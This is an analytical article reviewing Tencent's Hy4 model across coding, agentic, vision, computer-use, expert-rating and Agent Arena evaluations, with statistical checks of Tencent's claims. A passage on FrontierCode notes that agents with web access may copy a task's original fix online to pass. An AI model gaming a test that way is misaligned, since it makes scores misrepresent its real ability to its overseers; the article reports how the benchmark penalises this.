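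In MCP-Atlas, a model judge checks how many facts from a required list appear in the final reply. A task is passed if the reply covers at least 75% of the listed facts, so a reply can miss one of four and still pass.

Toolathlon is stricter because it checks what the model has done. Its original version has 108 tasks across 32 applications. For example, the model might have to read customers' emails and update their orders in a spreadsheet, which a script then checks. The model fails if it updates only nine of ten orders, even if its closing message is perfect. A high score on MCP-Atlas and a low one on Toolathlon would suggest that a model gathers information well but is less reliable at making changes.

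SkillsBench measures whether a model can use "skills", folders of instructions and scripts for a certain kind of job. Testers run the same tasks with and without the folders and compare the pass rates. 智东西 tried something similar by giving Hy4 a collection of skills for the 3D program Blender. Hy4 installed them and set up the MCP connection itself before starting on the 3D model.

### Code that works and code worth keeping

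FrontierCode is meant to test whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change into their code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, created it to address a weakness of coding tests that only run the program, which reward any working solution, however badly written. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the criteria include the quality of the model's own tests, the style of its code, and whether it kept to the requested scope. Grading combines automatic tests, written rubrics and other checking programs.

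Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how these criteria become a score. Each criterion has a weight, and a submission that fails any "blocker" criterion gets zero. The published score is the average over five attempts at each task. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the fifth fails a blocker, the average is 0.60. Cognition also publishes a simple pass rate, which differs from this score for the same model.

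In the example of the lost row, a model could pass every hidden test by copying the file-reading function and changing one line in the copy. This patch would get full credit on SWE-bench Pro, but a maintainer would probably reject it because they would have to make any later repair in both copies.

In tests built on public code, an agent with web access may find the original fix online and copy it. FrontierCode 1.1 permits ordinary internet use, such as reading documentation, but gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution. Scores from tests without this rule may include some copying, which would most benefit models that are good at searching.

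Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to FrontierCode 2.0, and Epoch AI lists the two versions separately. DeepSWE's versions should be listed separately too. Even within one version, test conditions differ between models. Some run in Claude Code, others in Codex, mini-SWE-agent or Devin, and Epoch's chart shows each model at the reasoning effort where it scored best. This keeps a poor default setting from lowering a model's score, but it slightly favours models with many settings, because chance tends to inflate the best of five noisy scores more than the best of two.

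爱范儿 asked Hy4 to copy Flighty, a flight-tracking app known for its design. Hy4 studied the app with a reverse-engineering tool and rebuilt its functions, including those Flighty reserves for paying users, but the reporters thought the first version looked machine-made. After more instructions, the second version was much better but still had errors in areas such as the map and in flight data that needed an outside service.

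The experiment is also relevant to Tencent's safety claims. The company says it kept offensive techniques, including reverse engineering, out of Hy4's training data, but Hy4 could evidently still do some reverse engineering with a suitable tool.

The outlet's shortest test was a single prompt for a realistic 3D pelican riding a bicycle. It judged the result on par with those of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, and far better than the previous version's crude pelican. The test is so popular that developers may train for it, so this result is weaker evidence of progress than the app.

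### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same job

雷峰网 gave Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro the same coding task in the same harness, Tencent's WorkBuddy. Each model had to build an interactive website that explains a four-cylinder car engine to a class, then open the finished page in a browser and fix any problems. The pistons, valves and crankshaft had to move in sync, and the teacher had to be able to stop the engine at any angle.

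| | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 min 11 s | 1 h 12 min 39 s |
| Requests to the model | 97 | 106 |
| Tool calls | 96 | 110 |
| Input tokens | about 13.92 million | about 9.38 million |
| Output tokens | about 133,300 | about 47,100 |

Both models delivered a working site, and 雷峰网 found it hard to say which model was more capable. Both sites start with cylinder 1 in its power stroke and the other three in exhaust, compression and intake. Hy4's site puts cylinder 2 in exhaust, cylinder 3 in compression and cylinder 4 in intake, which is correct for the common firing order 1-3-4-2.

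Hy4 finished 28 minutes earlier than Kimi, even though it wrote 2.8 times as many tokens. Averaged over the total time, including waits for tools, Hy4 wrote about 50 tokens per second and Kimi about 11. Much of Hy4's advantage therefore probably came from faster servers, and Kimi might have finished first on equally fast ones.

The input figures are high because an agent normally resends the session history with every request. Hy4 averaged about 144,000 input tokens per request and Kimi about 88,000. Providers can cache the repeated part and charge less for it. At the launch prices that 爱范儿 quotes, Hy4's session would cost about 7 yuan if all the input were cached and about 86 yuan if none were. The actual cost is between these, and it depends more on how well the harness reuses cached input than on how much the model writes.

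Hy4 found in the browser that a legend covered the crankshaft and a hint hid the cylinder numbers, and it moved both. It then wrote and passed 55 automatic checks. Testing its own work is good practice, but passing these checks is weaker evidence than passing a hidden test suite, because a model that misinterprets a requirement will usually repeat the error in its check.

Each model in the comparison made only one attempt at one task, in software that Tencent develops together with Hy4. Under those conditions, a draw with Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reasonable result for Hy4, but it does not confirm the lead in Tencent's table.

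Tencent has also used Hy4 to speed up its own training software. Hy4 and the company's research agent Hyra 2.0 looked for bottlenecks in the system that pretrains a small internal model and made several rounds of changes, according to 智东西. Training throughput, the amount of data processed per unit of time, rose by 20.1%, which shortens a training run of fixed size by about 17%. This was a long engineering task with a directly measurable result, but how impressive the result is depends on how well engineers had tuned the system beforehand. Without another model's attempt on the same code, it also doesn't show how Hy4 compares with its rivals.

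## Vision and computer use

智东西 considers vision the most substantial change between the preview and the finished Hy4. It is also the hardest change to quantify. The preview read only text, so there is no earlier score to compare, and Tencent's announcement gives no results for the new abilities it describes.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model represents tokens as vectors (lists of numbers) and cannot read pixels directly, so Hy4 has a second network, the vision encoder, that converts pictures into vectors. According to the model-card data that Local Model Watch collected, this encoder has 1.23 billion parameters, which Tencent does not count in its 770 billion total for the model.

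The encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a vector. Over many layers, it updates each vector with information from the others, so that the vector for a patch of red comes to reflect that the patch belongs to a scarf. A small network called an adapter then converts the vectors to the format of the language model, where each token is a vector of 6,144 numbers. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the words of the prompt.

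Large images use up a lot of the context window. If one visual token covers a square of *s* by *s* pixels, an image of width *W* and height *H* takes about *WH*/*s*² tokens. A common value for *s* is 28, though Tencent's may differ. At that value, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot takes about 2,600 tokens, so just under 400 screenshots would fit in Hy4's window.

Video uses more tokens because the model receives it as a series of still frames. A one-minute recording at two frames per second has 120 frames, which would take about 320,000 tokens at full size. Shrinking each frame to 640 by 360 pixels reduces this to about 35,000, but small text may become unreadable. The model can also miss an event that lasts a fifth of a second, because it may fall between two frames.

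The encoder is tiny compared with the language model. This is normal and not by itself a sign of weak vision, because most of the reasoning about a picture happens in the language model. But the language model can only use what the encoder passes on. If the encoder loses a detail, longer reasoning won't recover it, and the model has to process the picture again, for example by enlarging a section of it.

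### What vision tests ask

Tencent says that Hy4 can handle fine-grained image processing, complex chart analysis and visual mathematics. Researchers have standard tests for all of these.

CharXiv, a common test of chart reading, uses figures from research papers. An easy question might require reading the label of an axis. A harder one might require finding which of four curves falls most between two dates. To answer it, the model has to match the curves to the legend by colour, read the height of each curve at both dates and compare the drops. Misreading one height by one grid line can change the answer.

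MathVision does something similar with problems from mathematics competitions. A problem might require finding the area of a triangle whose side lengths appear only in the diagram. A model can fail by misreading the diagram or by making a mathematical mistake, and the score does not show which.

A model can also answer a visual question correctly without using the picture, when the wording or the answer options contain enough clues. MMMU-Pro, a test with university-level questions about images, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer. A simple check for other tests is to rerun the questions without the images. If a model scores 70% with them and 45% without them, only 25 points of its score depend on the images.

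The launch reports from 智东西 and 爱范儿 give no vision test scores for Hy4 in their text, and Tencent's base-model scores come from text tests. 智东西 does not mention vision among the areas where Hy4 beat other open models, though its list may not be complete. Tencent admitted at launch that visual questions were among Hy4's weaknesses, which suggests that vision is not among its strongest results.

For now, the claim that Hy4 performs well on vision tasks rests on Tencent's own tests, because the outside results in the press don't rank models on vision. *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (数智奔流, 2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, cites Artificial Analysis's general index and the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, on which Hy4 scored 31%, the highest of any Chinese model.

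Vision also does not set Hy4 apart from other open models, because its rivals already had it. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the company's own vision encoder, DeepSeek-ViT. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes text, images and video, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot had already centred an earlier model on vision at the start of the year, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports state-of-the-art vision results. It is still unclear how well Hy4 uses vision.

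### Operating a desktop

Computer use is a harder test of vision because the model has to act on what it sees. The best-known benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop with a browser, office programs and ordinary files.

Suppose the task is to sort a spreadsheet of orders by date and save it as a PDF in a specific folder. The harness first restores a virtual machine to a fixed starting state, with the spreadsheet open. It takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model returns an action, such as a click at a specific point, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot.

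After a few rounds the model has selected the table, opened the sorting dialog and chosen the date column. The next screenshot shows the orders in the right sequence, but the row with the column names is now at the bottom. The program treated it as an ordinary row because the checkbox for headings was empty. A careful model undoes the sorting, ticks the box and sorts again. It then exports the file, types the name of the folder and reports that it has finished. As in Terminal-Bench, a script then checks only the final state, in this case whether the PDF is in the right place and has the right contents.

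Errors can enter at every stage of this loop. The checkbox may be only 12 pixels wide, less than a fifth of the area of a 28-pixel square, so the encoder may not register whether it is ticked. The model may also detect the box but click beside it. If the harness halves the screenshot's width and height before sending it, it must double the model's coordinates, which turns a 6-pixel miss into a 12-pixel miss.

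Timing causes other mistakes. If the harness takes the screenshot before a slow dialog has opened, the model may conclude that its click failed and click again, hitting something inside the dialog. Some models also stop too early, for example before saving a file. Checking the last screenshot against the instruction would prevent this, but each check takes another step, and testers usually limit the number of steps.

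In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers rebuilt the benchmark as OSWorld-Verified and fixed more than 300 faults in its tasks, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a page on the AI-agent tracking site gentic.news. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

The same page gives Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, a score of 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified. Human experts reach 72.4%. gentic.news' *Holo3-35B-A3B* lists a specialised model that France's H Company released in April at 80.4%, averaged over two runs of up to 100 steps per task. With 369 tasks, the standard errors of the two models' scores are between 2 and 2.5 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the 17.1-point difference.

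Tencent's announcement gives no OSWorld result for Hy4, but any later result can be compared with these older scores. A score below about 63% would put Hy4 behind an open model that is ten months older. A score in the seventies would match human experts but be unremarkable by last spring's standards.

Readers also need to know whether the harness included a command line. With one, a model could sort the orders and create the PDF with a short script, without looking at the screen. A sensible agent would do this, since it is usually quicker and more reliable than clicking. The score would then partly measure programming, which Hy4 has been trained on much more than vision. Because Hy4 can work either way, two testers could get quite different results on the same tasks.

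Tencent trained Hy4 heavily for this kind of work. According to 数智奔流, the Hunyuan team and Tencent Cloud built sandboxes (isolated test environments) with several hundred applications where the model could practise repeatedly. Hy4 also received special training on professional software, including Blender and computer-aided design (CAD) tools, so a good result in Blender does not guarantee an equally good one in a program it has never used.

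### Trials by journalists

To test Hy4, 智东西 gave it a flat picture of Tencent's penguin mascot and asked for a 3D model in Blender, with space for a screen in the belly so that the penguin could serve as the case of an AI device.

Hy4 delivered a first version after 17 minutes. It had the red scarf, round belly and space for the screen, but the likeness needed work. Hy4 had also added openings for a USB-C socket, a loudspeaker and a microphone, which nobody had asked for but such a device would need. Over the next half hour or so, the reporter sent screenshots and pointed out differences from the original, and Hy4 revised the model six times, visibly improving it each time.

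The left eye took Hy4 the longest to get right. It is a white upright oval in the reference picture, but in several versions Hy4 drew a black curved line that seemed to float on the face. Hy4 drew the eye correctly only after enlarging the picture four and then eight times.

Enlarging the picture added no information, but it probably helped because of how the encoder divides an image. If the eye measured 20 by 30 pixels, it would cover less area than one 28-pixel square, and the encoder would have to represent it, along with part of the face, in one or two vectors. At four times the width and height, the eye would fill about 12 squares, and at eight times, about 49. Hy4 may also have drawn a typical cartoon eye until the enlarged picture clearly showed the actual one.

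智东西 concluded that Hy4 was good at checking geometry but weaker at checking appearance. It suspected that this was partly because of how most models build 3D objects. They write commands with exact sizes and positions, and can read back only sizes and positions. Hy4 could use these to confirm that an eye was 8 millimetres wide and in the right position, but it had to render the object and compare the two pictures to find out that the eye looked wrong.

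The outlet's other vision tasks went more smoothly. To redesign the outlet's website in the style of another one, Hy4 read the code of both and took screenshots to judge proportions and colours, which are hard to infer from code. The redesign took three or four rounds of feedback. The first version of the SpaceX slide deck, however, was full of dense text. Although Hy4 can view slides, it apparently did not notice the problem, and it added charts and pictures from the company's documents only after the reporter complained.

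智东西 also had Hy4 operate WeChat on a computer. Hy4 completed every step of posting a comment and clicked in the right places, but it was so slow that the outlet showed its recording at 20 times normal speed. In a second task, it opened a group chat, scrolled through the messages and summarised them in about two minutes, using only the screen. The summary was fairly complete, gave clear times and included corrections to an article that were visible only in a picture.

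Speed matters more here than in most tasks because Hy4 takes over the mouse. The reporter could not use the computer while it worked without risking an interruption. A user who has to wait two minutes may prefer to skim the chat. Running Hy4 on a separate virtual machine would avoid this problem if the user is willing to log in to WeChat there.

Both programs also suited Hy4, since its special training included Blender and Tencent makes WeChat. The trial had no rival model and no fixed set of tasks, so it illustrates how Hy4 works but does not measure its ability.

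According to 爱范儿, Hy4 can also imitate a screen recording that a user uploads, and it can keep taking screenshots of its own work and improving it.

This is a demanding use of video because a recording of a game, for example, shows what happened but not the rules behind it. If the player never loses in the recording, the model has to guess what happens after a defeat. Screenshots also reveal only some of the faults. A misplaced button is easy to see in a single image, but the model would have to play the game or compare a series of frames to notice that a character reacts too slowly.

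## Blind expert ratings and Tencent's internal work tests

For work that has no answer key, such as an investment memo, Tencent asked professionals in the field to rate the results. It ran two blind evaluations, one of the Hy4 preview in engineering and one of the final Hy4 in finance. Tencent's model had the highest published average in both, but most of its leads are small enough to be due to chance.

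In a blind evaluation, each model might be asked to value a bus manufacturer from the company's last five annual reports. An expert receives the models' spreadsheets, labelled only with letters and ideally in random order, checks the formulas and assumptions, and scores each one. The organiser then restores the names and averages each model's scores over all tasks.

Hiding the models' names keeps raters from favouring a brand they know, but an expert who uses one of the models every day may still recognise it by the length, layout or tone of its answers.

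### The finance ratings

The Hunyuan team ran the finance test with FiT, Tencent's financial technology business. According to 数智奔流, 213 experts took part, 153 of them from leading outside institutions, and the test covered 579 real tasks. Hy4 averaged 3.04 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 2.97. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both averaged 2.68. *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报* (李信马, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the same scores.

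Neither report gives the rating scale or the criteria. The maximum was probably 4, as in the preview's engineering test. An average near 3 could then mean that almost every answer earned a 3, or that half earned a 2 and half a 4. A bank would much prefer a model that almost always earned a 3, because the bank could predict how much checking each answer needs.

The number of ratings per task is also missing, but it was probably small. Four models and 579 tasks make 2,316 answers, so the average expert had to read about 11 even if each answer was rated only once. Three ratings per answer would raise that to about 33, which is a lot of financial analysis to check carefully. A harsh or generous rater would affect every model equally if the same expert rated all four answers to a task. Otherwise, some of the differences between models would come from differences between raters.

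Tencent describes Hy4 as first among open-source models, and all four published scores are for open models. Tencent may have rated closed models without publishing their scores, or it may not have tested any. Either way, the finance result does not show how far Hy4 is from GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

Kimi's low score is the most surprising part of the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of both Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Artificial Analysis's general index, yet it finished 0.29 points behind DeepSeek here. It may be weak at finance in particular, the harness may have suited it badly, or it may have run out of time on long tasks. A few example answers from each model would help tell these explanations apart.

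Tencent also trained Hy4 for financial work. 李信马 reports that the company built several thousand workspaces and more than ten thousand tasks from real financial settings to teach the model the procedures of fund research, securities analysis, corporate finance, tax accounting and other fields. This training is legitimate and benefits customers in finance. But if the same team designed both the training tasks and the test, the two may share file formats, house style and standards for a good answer. Hy4 would then have an advantage that it would lose at a bank with other conventions, even if its training data included none of the 579 test tasks.

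李信马 tried out the finance skills in WorkBuddy by having Hy4 write a research report on Tencent's shares. The job took almost two hours, hit several errors and used up the free quota. The finished report was very optimistic and attributed the share price's 32% fall in 2026 to investors misreading Tencent's AI spending and smaller share buybacks.

That view may be right, and a single report cannot show whether Hy4 is biased towards Tencent. An easy way to check would be to give Kimi K3.1 Pro the same prompt and ask Hy4 for a similar report on Alibaba. The errors along the way also matter for the expert ratings, because an average over finished documents would overstate a model's usefulness if the organiser dropped failed runs instead of scoring them as zero.

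In another trial, the newspaper 科创板日报 asked for a comparison of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu from the viewpoints of four finance jobs, based on the companies' financial reports since 2020. The tester thought the result was close to an intern's first draft, according to 数智奔流. That is useful, but someone senior would still have to review it.

### The engineering ratings

The preview's test, in August, was smaller and entirely internal, with 163 Tencent experts rating the models' outputs on 203 engineering tasks. The maximum score was 4, according to Tencent's announcement of the preview. This test is easier to assess than the finance one because the model card also gives the shares of wins, ties and losses.

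| Rival | Preview's average | Rival's average | Preview won | Tied | Preview lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 51.2% | 7.9% | 40.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 46.8% | 12.8% | 40.4% |

A sign test checks whether such a result could be luck. It ignores ties and the size of each win. If two models are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss, so the number of wins (*W*) minus the number of losses (*L*) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(*W* + *L*). The test statistic is therefore *z* = (*W* − *L*)/√(*W* + *L*). By convention, a *z* between −1.96 and 1.96 is compatible with chance.

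Using the test means assuming that Tencent counted one result per task. The percentages support this, since all six match whole numbers of tasks out of 203. The Kimi K3 percentages correspond to 104 wins, 16 ties and 83 losses. A random percentage with one decimal place would match a whole number out of 203 only about one time in five, so six matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Hy4 had 104 wins and 83 losses against Kimi K3, which gives *z* = (104 − 83)/√187, or about 1.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about one time in seven. Against GLM-5.3, Hy4 had 95 wins and 82 losses, which gives a *z* of about 1.0. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance more than one time in three.

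Neither lead is therefore good evidence that the preview was better, but this doesn't show that the models were equal. Excluding ties, the preview won 55.6% of tasks against Kimi K3. Its true share is plausibly between about 48% and 63%, so the preview could be anywhere from slightly worse than Kimi K3 to clearly better. With the same shares of wins and losses, Tencent would have needed about 330 tasks to rule out equal performance.

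Which rival came closer also depends on the measure. In average score, Kimi K3 trailed the preview by 0.05 points and GLM-5.3 by 0.07, but the preview had 21 more wins than losses against Kimi K3 and only 13 more against GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 probably won by larger margins when it did win, which affects an average but not a sign test.

Tencent wrote only that the preview came out "slightly ahead". Jing Daily's headline, *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot*, is stronger, but the article calls the margin slim and adds that third-party benchmarks "tell a messier story".

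Blind rating cannot remove a possible bias toward Tencent's own work habits. Tencent built the preview's training data with its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts, around their daily work. The raters were also Tencent experts. Some may have helped make the training data, and the others probably share many of the same habits. If Tencent's engineers like short functions and detailed comments, for example, a model trained on their work will tend to write that way, and a colleague may score its code higher without knowing which model wrote it.

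### Is the finance lead more than luck?

To test the finance scores for statistical significance, readers would need Tencent to publish either the wins, ties and losses against each rival, for a sign test, or the standard deviation *s* of the difference between two models' scores on the same task. Hy4 leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 0.07 points on 579 tasks, so *z* = 0.07/(*s*/√579), or about 1.7/*s*. The lead would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 only if *s* were below about 0.86 points.

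The engineering test gives a rough check on this estimate, because the preview's lead over GLM-5.3 was also 0.07 points. If Hy4 won and lost against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in finance at the same rates as the preview did in that test, 579 tasks would give a *z* of about 1.6. Hy4's lead over DeepSeek is therefore probably somewhat better supported than the preview's leads were, but it could still be luck.

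Chance does not plausibly explain the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. For a gap of 0.36 points, the same formula gives 8.7/*s*, so the result would be doubtful only if *s* were above 4, which is practically impossible on a scale that ends at 4. The calculation assumes that every model answered all the tasks and that the ratings are independent. Several ratings from one expert are not fully independent, but this would hardly change the conclusion for so large a gap. The calculation does not account for bias in the choice of tasks or harness, which affects a large test as much as a small one.

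Both evaluations included GLM-5.3, which the Hy4 preview led by 0.07 points in August and the final Hy4 led by 0.36 in November. These leads cannot be compared to measure progress between the two versions, because Tencent also changed the subject, the tasks and most of the raters.

### WorkBuddy, WorkIndex and TenureTrail

Tencent's other internal tests cover more kinds of work, but the company has published less about them. 数智奔流 reports that Hy4 averaged 83.18 points and passed 96.15% of the tests in an evaluation of office work in WorkBuddy. It also reports that Hy4 ranked first in China in nine of 12 scenarios.

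The pass rate of 96.15% matches 25 passes out of 26. If it is a simple share of tasks and there were fewer than 400 tasks, their number must be a multiple of 26. The test could have had as few as 26 tasks, with one failure. If the 12 scenarios also had equal numbers of tasks, there were at least 156 tasks, with six failures. In either case, the test is too easy for its pass rate to show whether another model is better than Hy4, because even a perfect score would be less than four points higher.

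The nine first places may not belong to this evaluation. *腾讯混元Hy4*, a broker's note (Guosheng Securities, 2026), attributes them to 12 tests of "coding and related" abilities and lists the WorkBuddy scores separately. If the note is right, the WorkBuddy scores have no published comparison with any rival. Both accounts rank Hy4 only within China, so they leave out the US models.

On WorkIndex, another of Tencent's internal evaluations, Hy4 flash scored 42.1 and the preview 39.7, according to 未来装备库 (2026), in *腾讯混元Hy4 flash开源，对国内AI赛道影响有多大？*. An AI system wrote that article from public information, so its numbers are less reliable than Tencent's own would be. The article gives no score for the final Hy4 and doesn't explain what a point means. If the numbers are right, Tencent's small model had caught up with a much larger one in less than three months, at least on Tencent's own test of office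 work.

Tencent ranks Hy4 first among open models on TenureTrail, which has 123 research tasks in seven disciplines. 智东西 reports that the tasks are executable, which presumably means the model has to run code or a simulation, not just describe a method. Tencent says Hy4 did well in mathematics, physical modelling, earth and environmental science, systems engineering, and social and economic decisions. If the tasks are split evenly, each discipline has about 18. A 50% pass rate on 18 tasks has a standard error of nearly 12 percentage points, so the results for single disciplines are much less certain than the overall ranking. Tencent gave neither Hy4's score nor the size of its lead.

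Tencent's professional game developers helped improve how Hy4 handles game logic and engines such as Unity and Unreal, according to 吴佳楠 (2026) in *腾讯混元Hy4发布，胜负手押在办公协同*. Guosheng Securities puts Hy4's gains over the preview on the two game tests at 19.1% and 9.8%. Tencent did not release the underlying scores.

Outsiders can't rerun any of these tests because Tencent has not released the tasks. It has also said little about who wrote them. The finance test was a joint project of the Hunyuan team and FiT, and Tencent calls its tasks real, which suggests that at least some came from people's actual work. The experts may even have brought their own tasks, which would make the test more realistic and limit Tencent's control over the questions.

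Two of Tencent's research results are easier to check because, 智东西 reports, Tencent has released the models. Hy4 and the research agent Hyra 2.0 developed HyCell, which models single-cell biology, and HyPDE, which predicts physical simulations. HyCell has 16 million parameters, about a fourteenth as many as the leading model, Stack, but performed about as well overall on seven cell atlases that were not in its training data. HyPDE had smaller errors than Walrus, the best earlier model, on nine of 13 datasets for single-step predictions, on ten for forecasts of up to 20 steps, and on eight for longer ones.

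Anyone with the right data can test these claims, which is an advantage over a ranking on TenureTrail. But the claims are evidence about a whole research project, including Hyra 2.0 and any people who guided the work, not about Hy4 alone.

### What private tests can show

Private tests do have strengths that public ones lack. Public benchmarks are limited to tasks that can be shared and that a program can grade, which rules out much of what people do at work. A company can test a model on its own messy folders, half-finished spreadsheets and confidential code, and ask the person who knows the job whether the result is good. Tencent is well placed to do this because WorkBuddy got an early lead among AI agents for office work, as Caixin's *腾讯发布新模型混元Hy4 首次引入视觉理解能力* (关聪, 2026) notes. Tencent's senior executive vice president, Tang Daosheng (汤道生), has argued that the first half of the AI race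 was about parameters and test scores, and that the second is about what users get out of a model in a particular situation.

Private tasks are also less likely to end up in Tencent's or its rivals' training data. Tencent based its admission that Hy4 is far behind the best closed models on some of its private tests, so it doesn't use them only to praise Hy4.

Developer-run tests are open to bias because the developer chooses the tasks, the rivals and the raters, and then decides which results to publish. Selective publication alone can produce a first place. Suppose a company runs five tests, each comparing its own model with three equally good rivals. The chance that its model comes first in at least one is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. If the company publishes only that test, the announcement can mislead even if every number in it is correct. There is no sign that Tencent did this with the finance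 ratings, but readers can't rule it out without a list of the expert tests it ran.

The ranking "first among open-source models" covers only the models that Tencent tested. The published finance scores leave out Alibaba's Qwen models, although Alibaba is one of Tencent's main competitors in China. Tencent may have had practical reasons, such as the time it takes to organise 213 experts.

The Hunyuan team defended its approach in the two-hour Reddit session on 21 November, which included Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. According to Yicai Global, the team said that it does not deliberately pursue leaderboards when it develops a model, and that it fixes problems with better training data and a varied set of internal evaluations. It named Agents' Last Exam as one of the newer public tests on which it reports results. Yicai Global adds that Hunyuan stopped chasing benchmark scores after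 Yao took charge.

If the statement is accurate, it is a good reason to trust Hy4's scores on public benchmarks somewhat more and its internal scores somewhat less. A team that uses internal evaluations to find and fix weaknesses is working to improve its results on them, as another team might with a leaderboard, and its rivals can't do the same.

Choosing between training runs has a similar effect. Suppose a team has ten equally good versions of a model and measures each with a standard error of two points. If it picks the version with the highest score and publishes that score, it will overstate the model's ability by about three points on average, through luck. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of tasks would remove this bias.

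If a program or a model grades WorkIndex, the test is more exposed to this problem than the expert ratings, because a team can run it on every new version. Hiring 213 experts each time would be far too slow and expensive. The finance test is probably the most informative of Tencent's internal results, both for this reason and because most of its raters came from outside the company.

Tencent could make its ratings much more convincing while keeping its confidential tasks private. It could publish the wins, ties and losses for the finance evaluation in one line, as it did for the preview. It could also publish the non-confidential engineering tasks from August, with all three models' answers and scores. Those tasks would then be useless for testing future models, but outside engineers could rate the same answers and see whether they agree with Tencent's staff.

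## Agent Arena: ratings from real user sessions

Agent Arena scores models on tasks that members of the public give to an AI agent on Arena's website, so Tencent chose neither the tasks nor the raters. Because Arena also supplies the harness, Hy4 doesn't have the advantage it has in Tencent's own WorkBuddy.

By 6 November, two days after its launch, Hy4 had a net improvement score of +5.4%, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). That made it the highest-ranked Chinese model and 13th overall.

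### How a session becomes a score

When a user starts a session, Arena assigns it a random model and never reveals which one. Suppose the treasurer of a sports club uploads a list of membership fees and asks for a web page that shows who hasn't paid. The model can run commands in a sandbox, write files and search the web. It mistypes a file name, causing a command to fail, but recovers and builds the page. The treasurer points out that the page wrongly includes people who joined last week. The model fixes this, and the treasurer writes "looks great" and clicks the approve button.

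When Hy4 launched, Arena drew five signals from such sessions. It had redefined two of them in the autumn, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, and the table gives the newer definitions.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for a task |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints |
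| Steerability | How often the user has to correct the model, with more weight on repeated corrections |
| Bash reliability | How many of the model's commands fail through its own mistakes |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model calls a tool that does not exist |

The treasurer's session succeeds on the first, second and last signals. The correction lowers the model's steerability, and the mistyped file name lowers its bash reliability (Bash is a common command-line program).

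For each signal, Arena scores model *m* as *Y*ₘ − (1/*M*) Σ *Y*ⱼ, where *Y*ₘ is the model's average outcome and the sum runs over all *M* models in the ranking. If users approve 62% of one model's tasks, and the approval rates of all models average 55%, the model scores +7% for confirmed success. Net improvement is the unweighted average of the signal scores. Every model counts equally in the baseline, including small and old ones, so a positive score is fairly easy to get.

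Arena assigns models at random, so over thousands of sessions they get a similar mix of users and tasks, and Arena does not need to estimate how difficult each one is. The mix can still differ between models that joined at different times. A model that joined in November has no sessions from September, when people may have brought different work. For example, users have been able to connect their GitHub code repositories since 26 August, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, and this may have brought in more programming jobs. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

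### From the preview to the final model

Arena published several scores for the Hy4 family, and the same number appears twice for different reasons.

| Version | Time of score (2026) | Net improvement | Rank | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | probably before 12 October | +5.4% | 10th | $0.26 |
| Hy4 preview | early November | +1.1% | 25th | not given |
| Hy4, first score | early November | +4.7% | 14th | $0.55 |
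| Hy4, over 12,000 sessions | 6 November | +5.4% | 13th | $0.57 |

Arena compared the preview's +1.1% with the final model's +4.7%. If both scores come from the same edition of the ranking, the final model scored 3.6 points higher than the preview, which fits Tencent's account of extensive further training.

The preview's own decline from +5.4% to +1.1% is harder to explain. 凤凰网's report of 4 November gives the higher score, based on more than 14,500 sessions. It includes a signal named "Bash Recovery", which measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command. Arena replaced that signal on 12 October with one that counts failures per command, so the report's data probably predate the change. The preview scored +7.5% on the old measure but ranked only 41st on the new one, so it apparently made many mistakes at the command line but corrected them quickly.

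The competition had also become stronger. Arena (2026) listed 49 models on 13 August, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all joined in September or early October. If 20 new models join a field of 49 and average 10 points above the field's mean, every older model's score falls by 2.9 points. The preview originally scored +12% on confirmed success and the final Hy4 scored +8.7%, a difference of about this size, although Arena had not changed how it measures this signal. Unless users really found the final model less successful than the preview, the baseline had risen by at least three points.

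### The missing component

凤凰网 reports four component scores for the final Hy4, which Arena published before the update to +5.4%.

| Signal | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | +8.7% | 11th |
| Praise versus complaint | +3.8% | 18th |
| Steerability | +5.7% | 14th |
| Bash reliability | +6.2% | 20th |

The four published component scores average 6.1%, well above the overall +4.7%. The missing fifth component is tool hallucination. If all five are weighted equally, they must add up to 23.5. The four published scores add up to 24.4, so the tool hallucination score would be −0.9%. Because of rounding, the true value could be between about −1.4% and −0.4%.

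Hy4 therefore called nonexistent tools slightly more often than the average model, in roughly one extra task out of 110. Arena also counts badly formatted calls that produce a meaningless tool name, so faulty output formatting may have been the cause. Arena had found no such errors in the preview.

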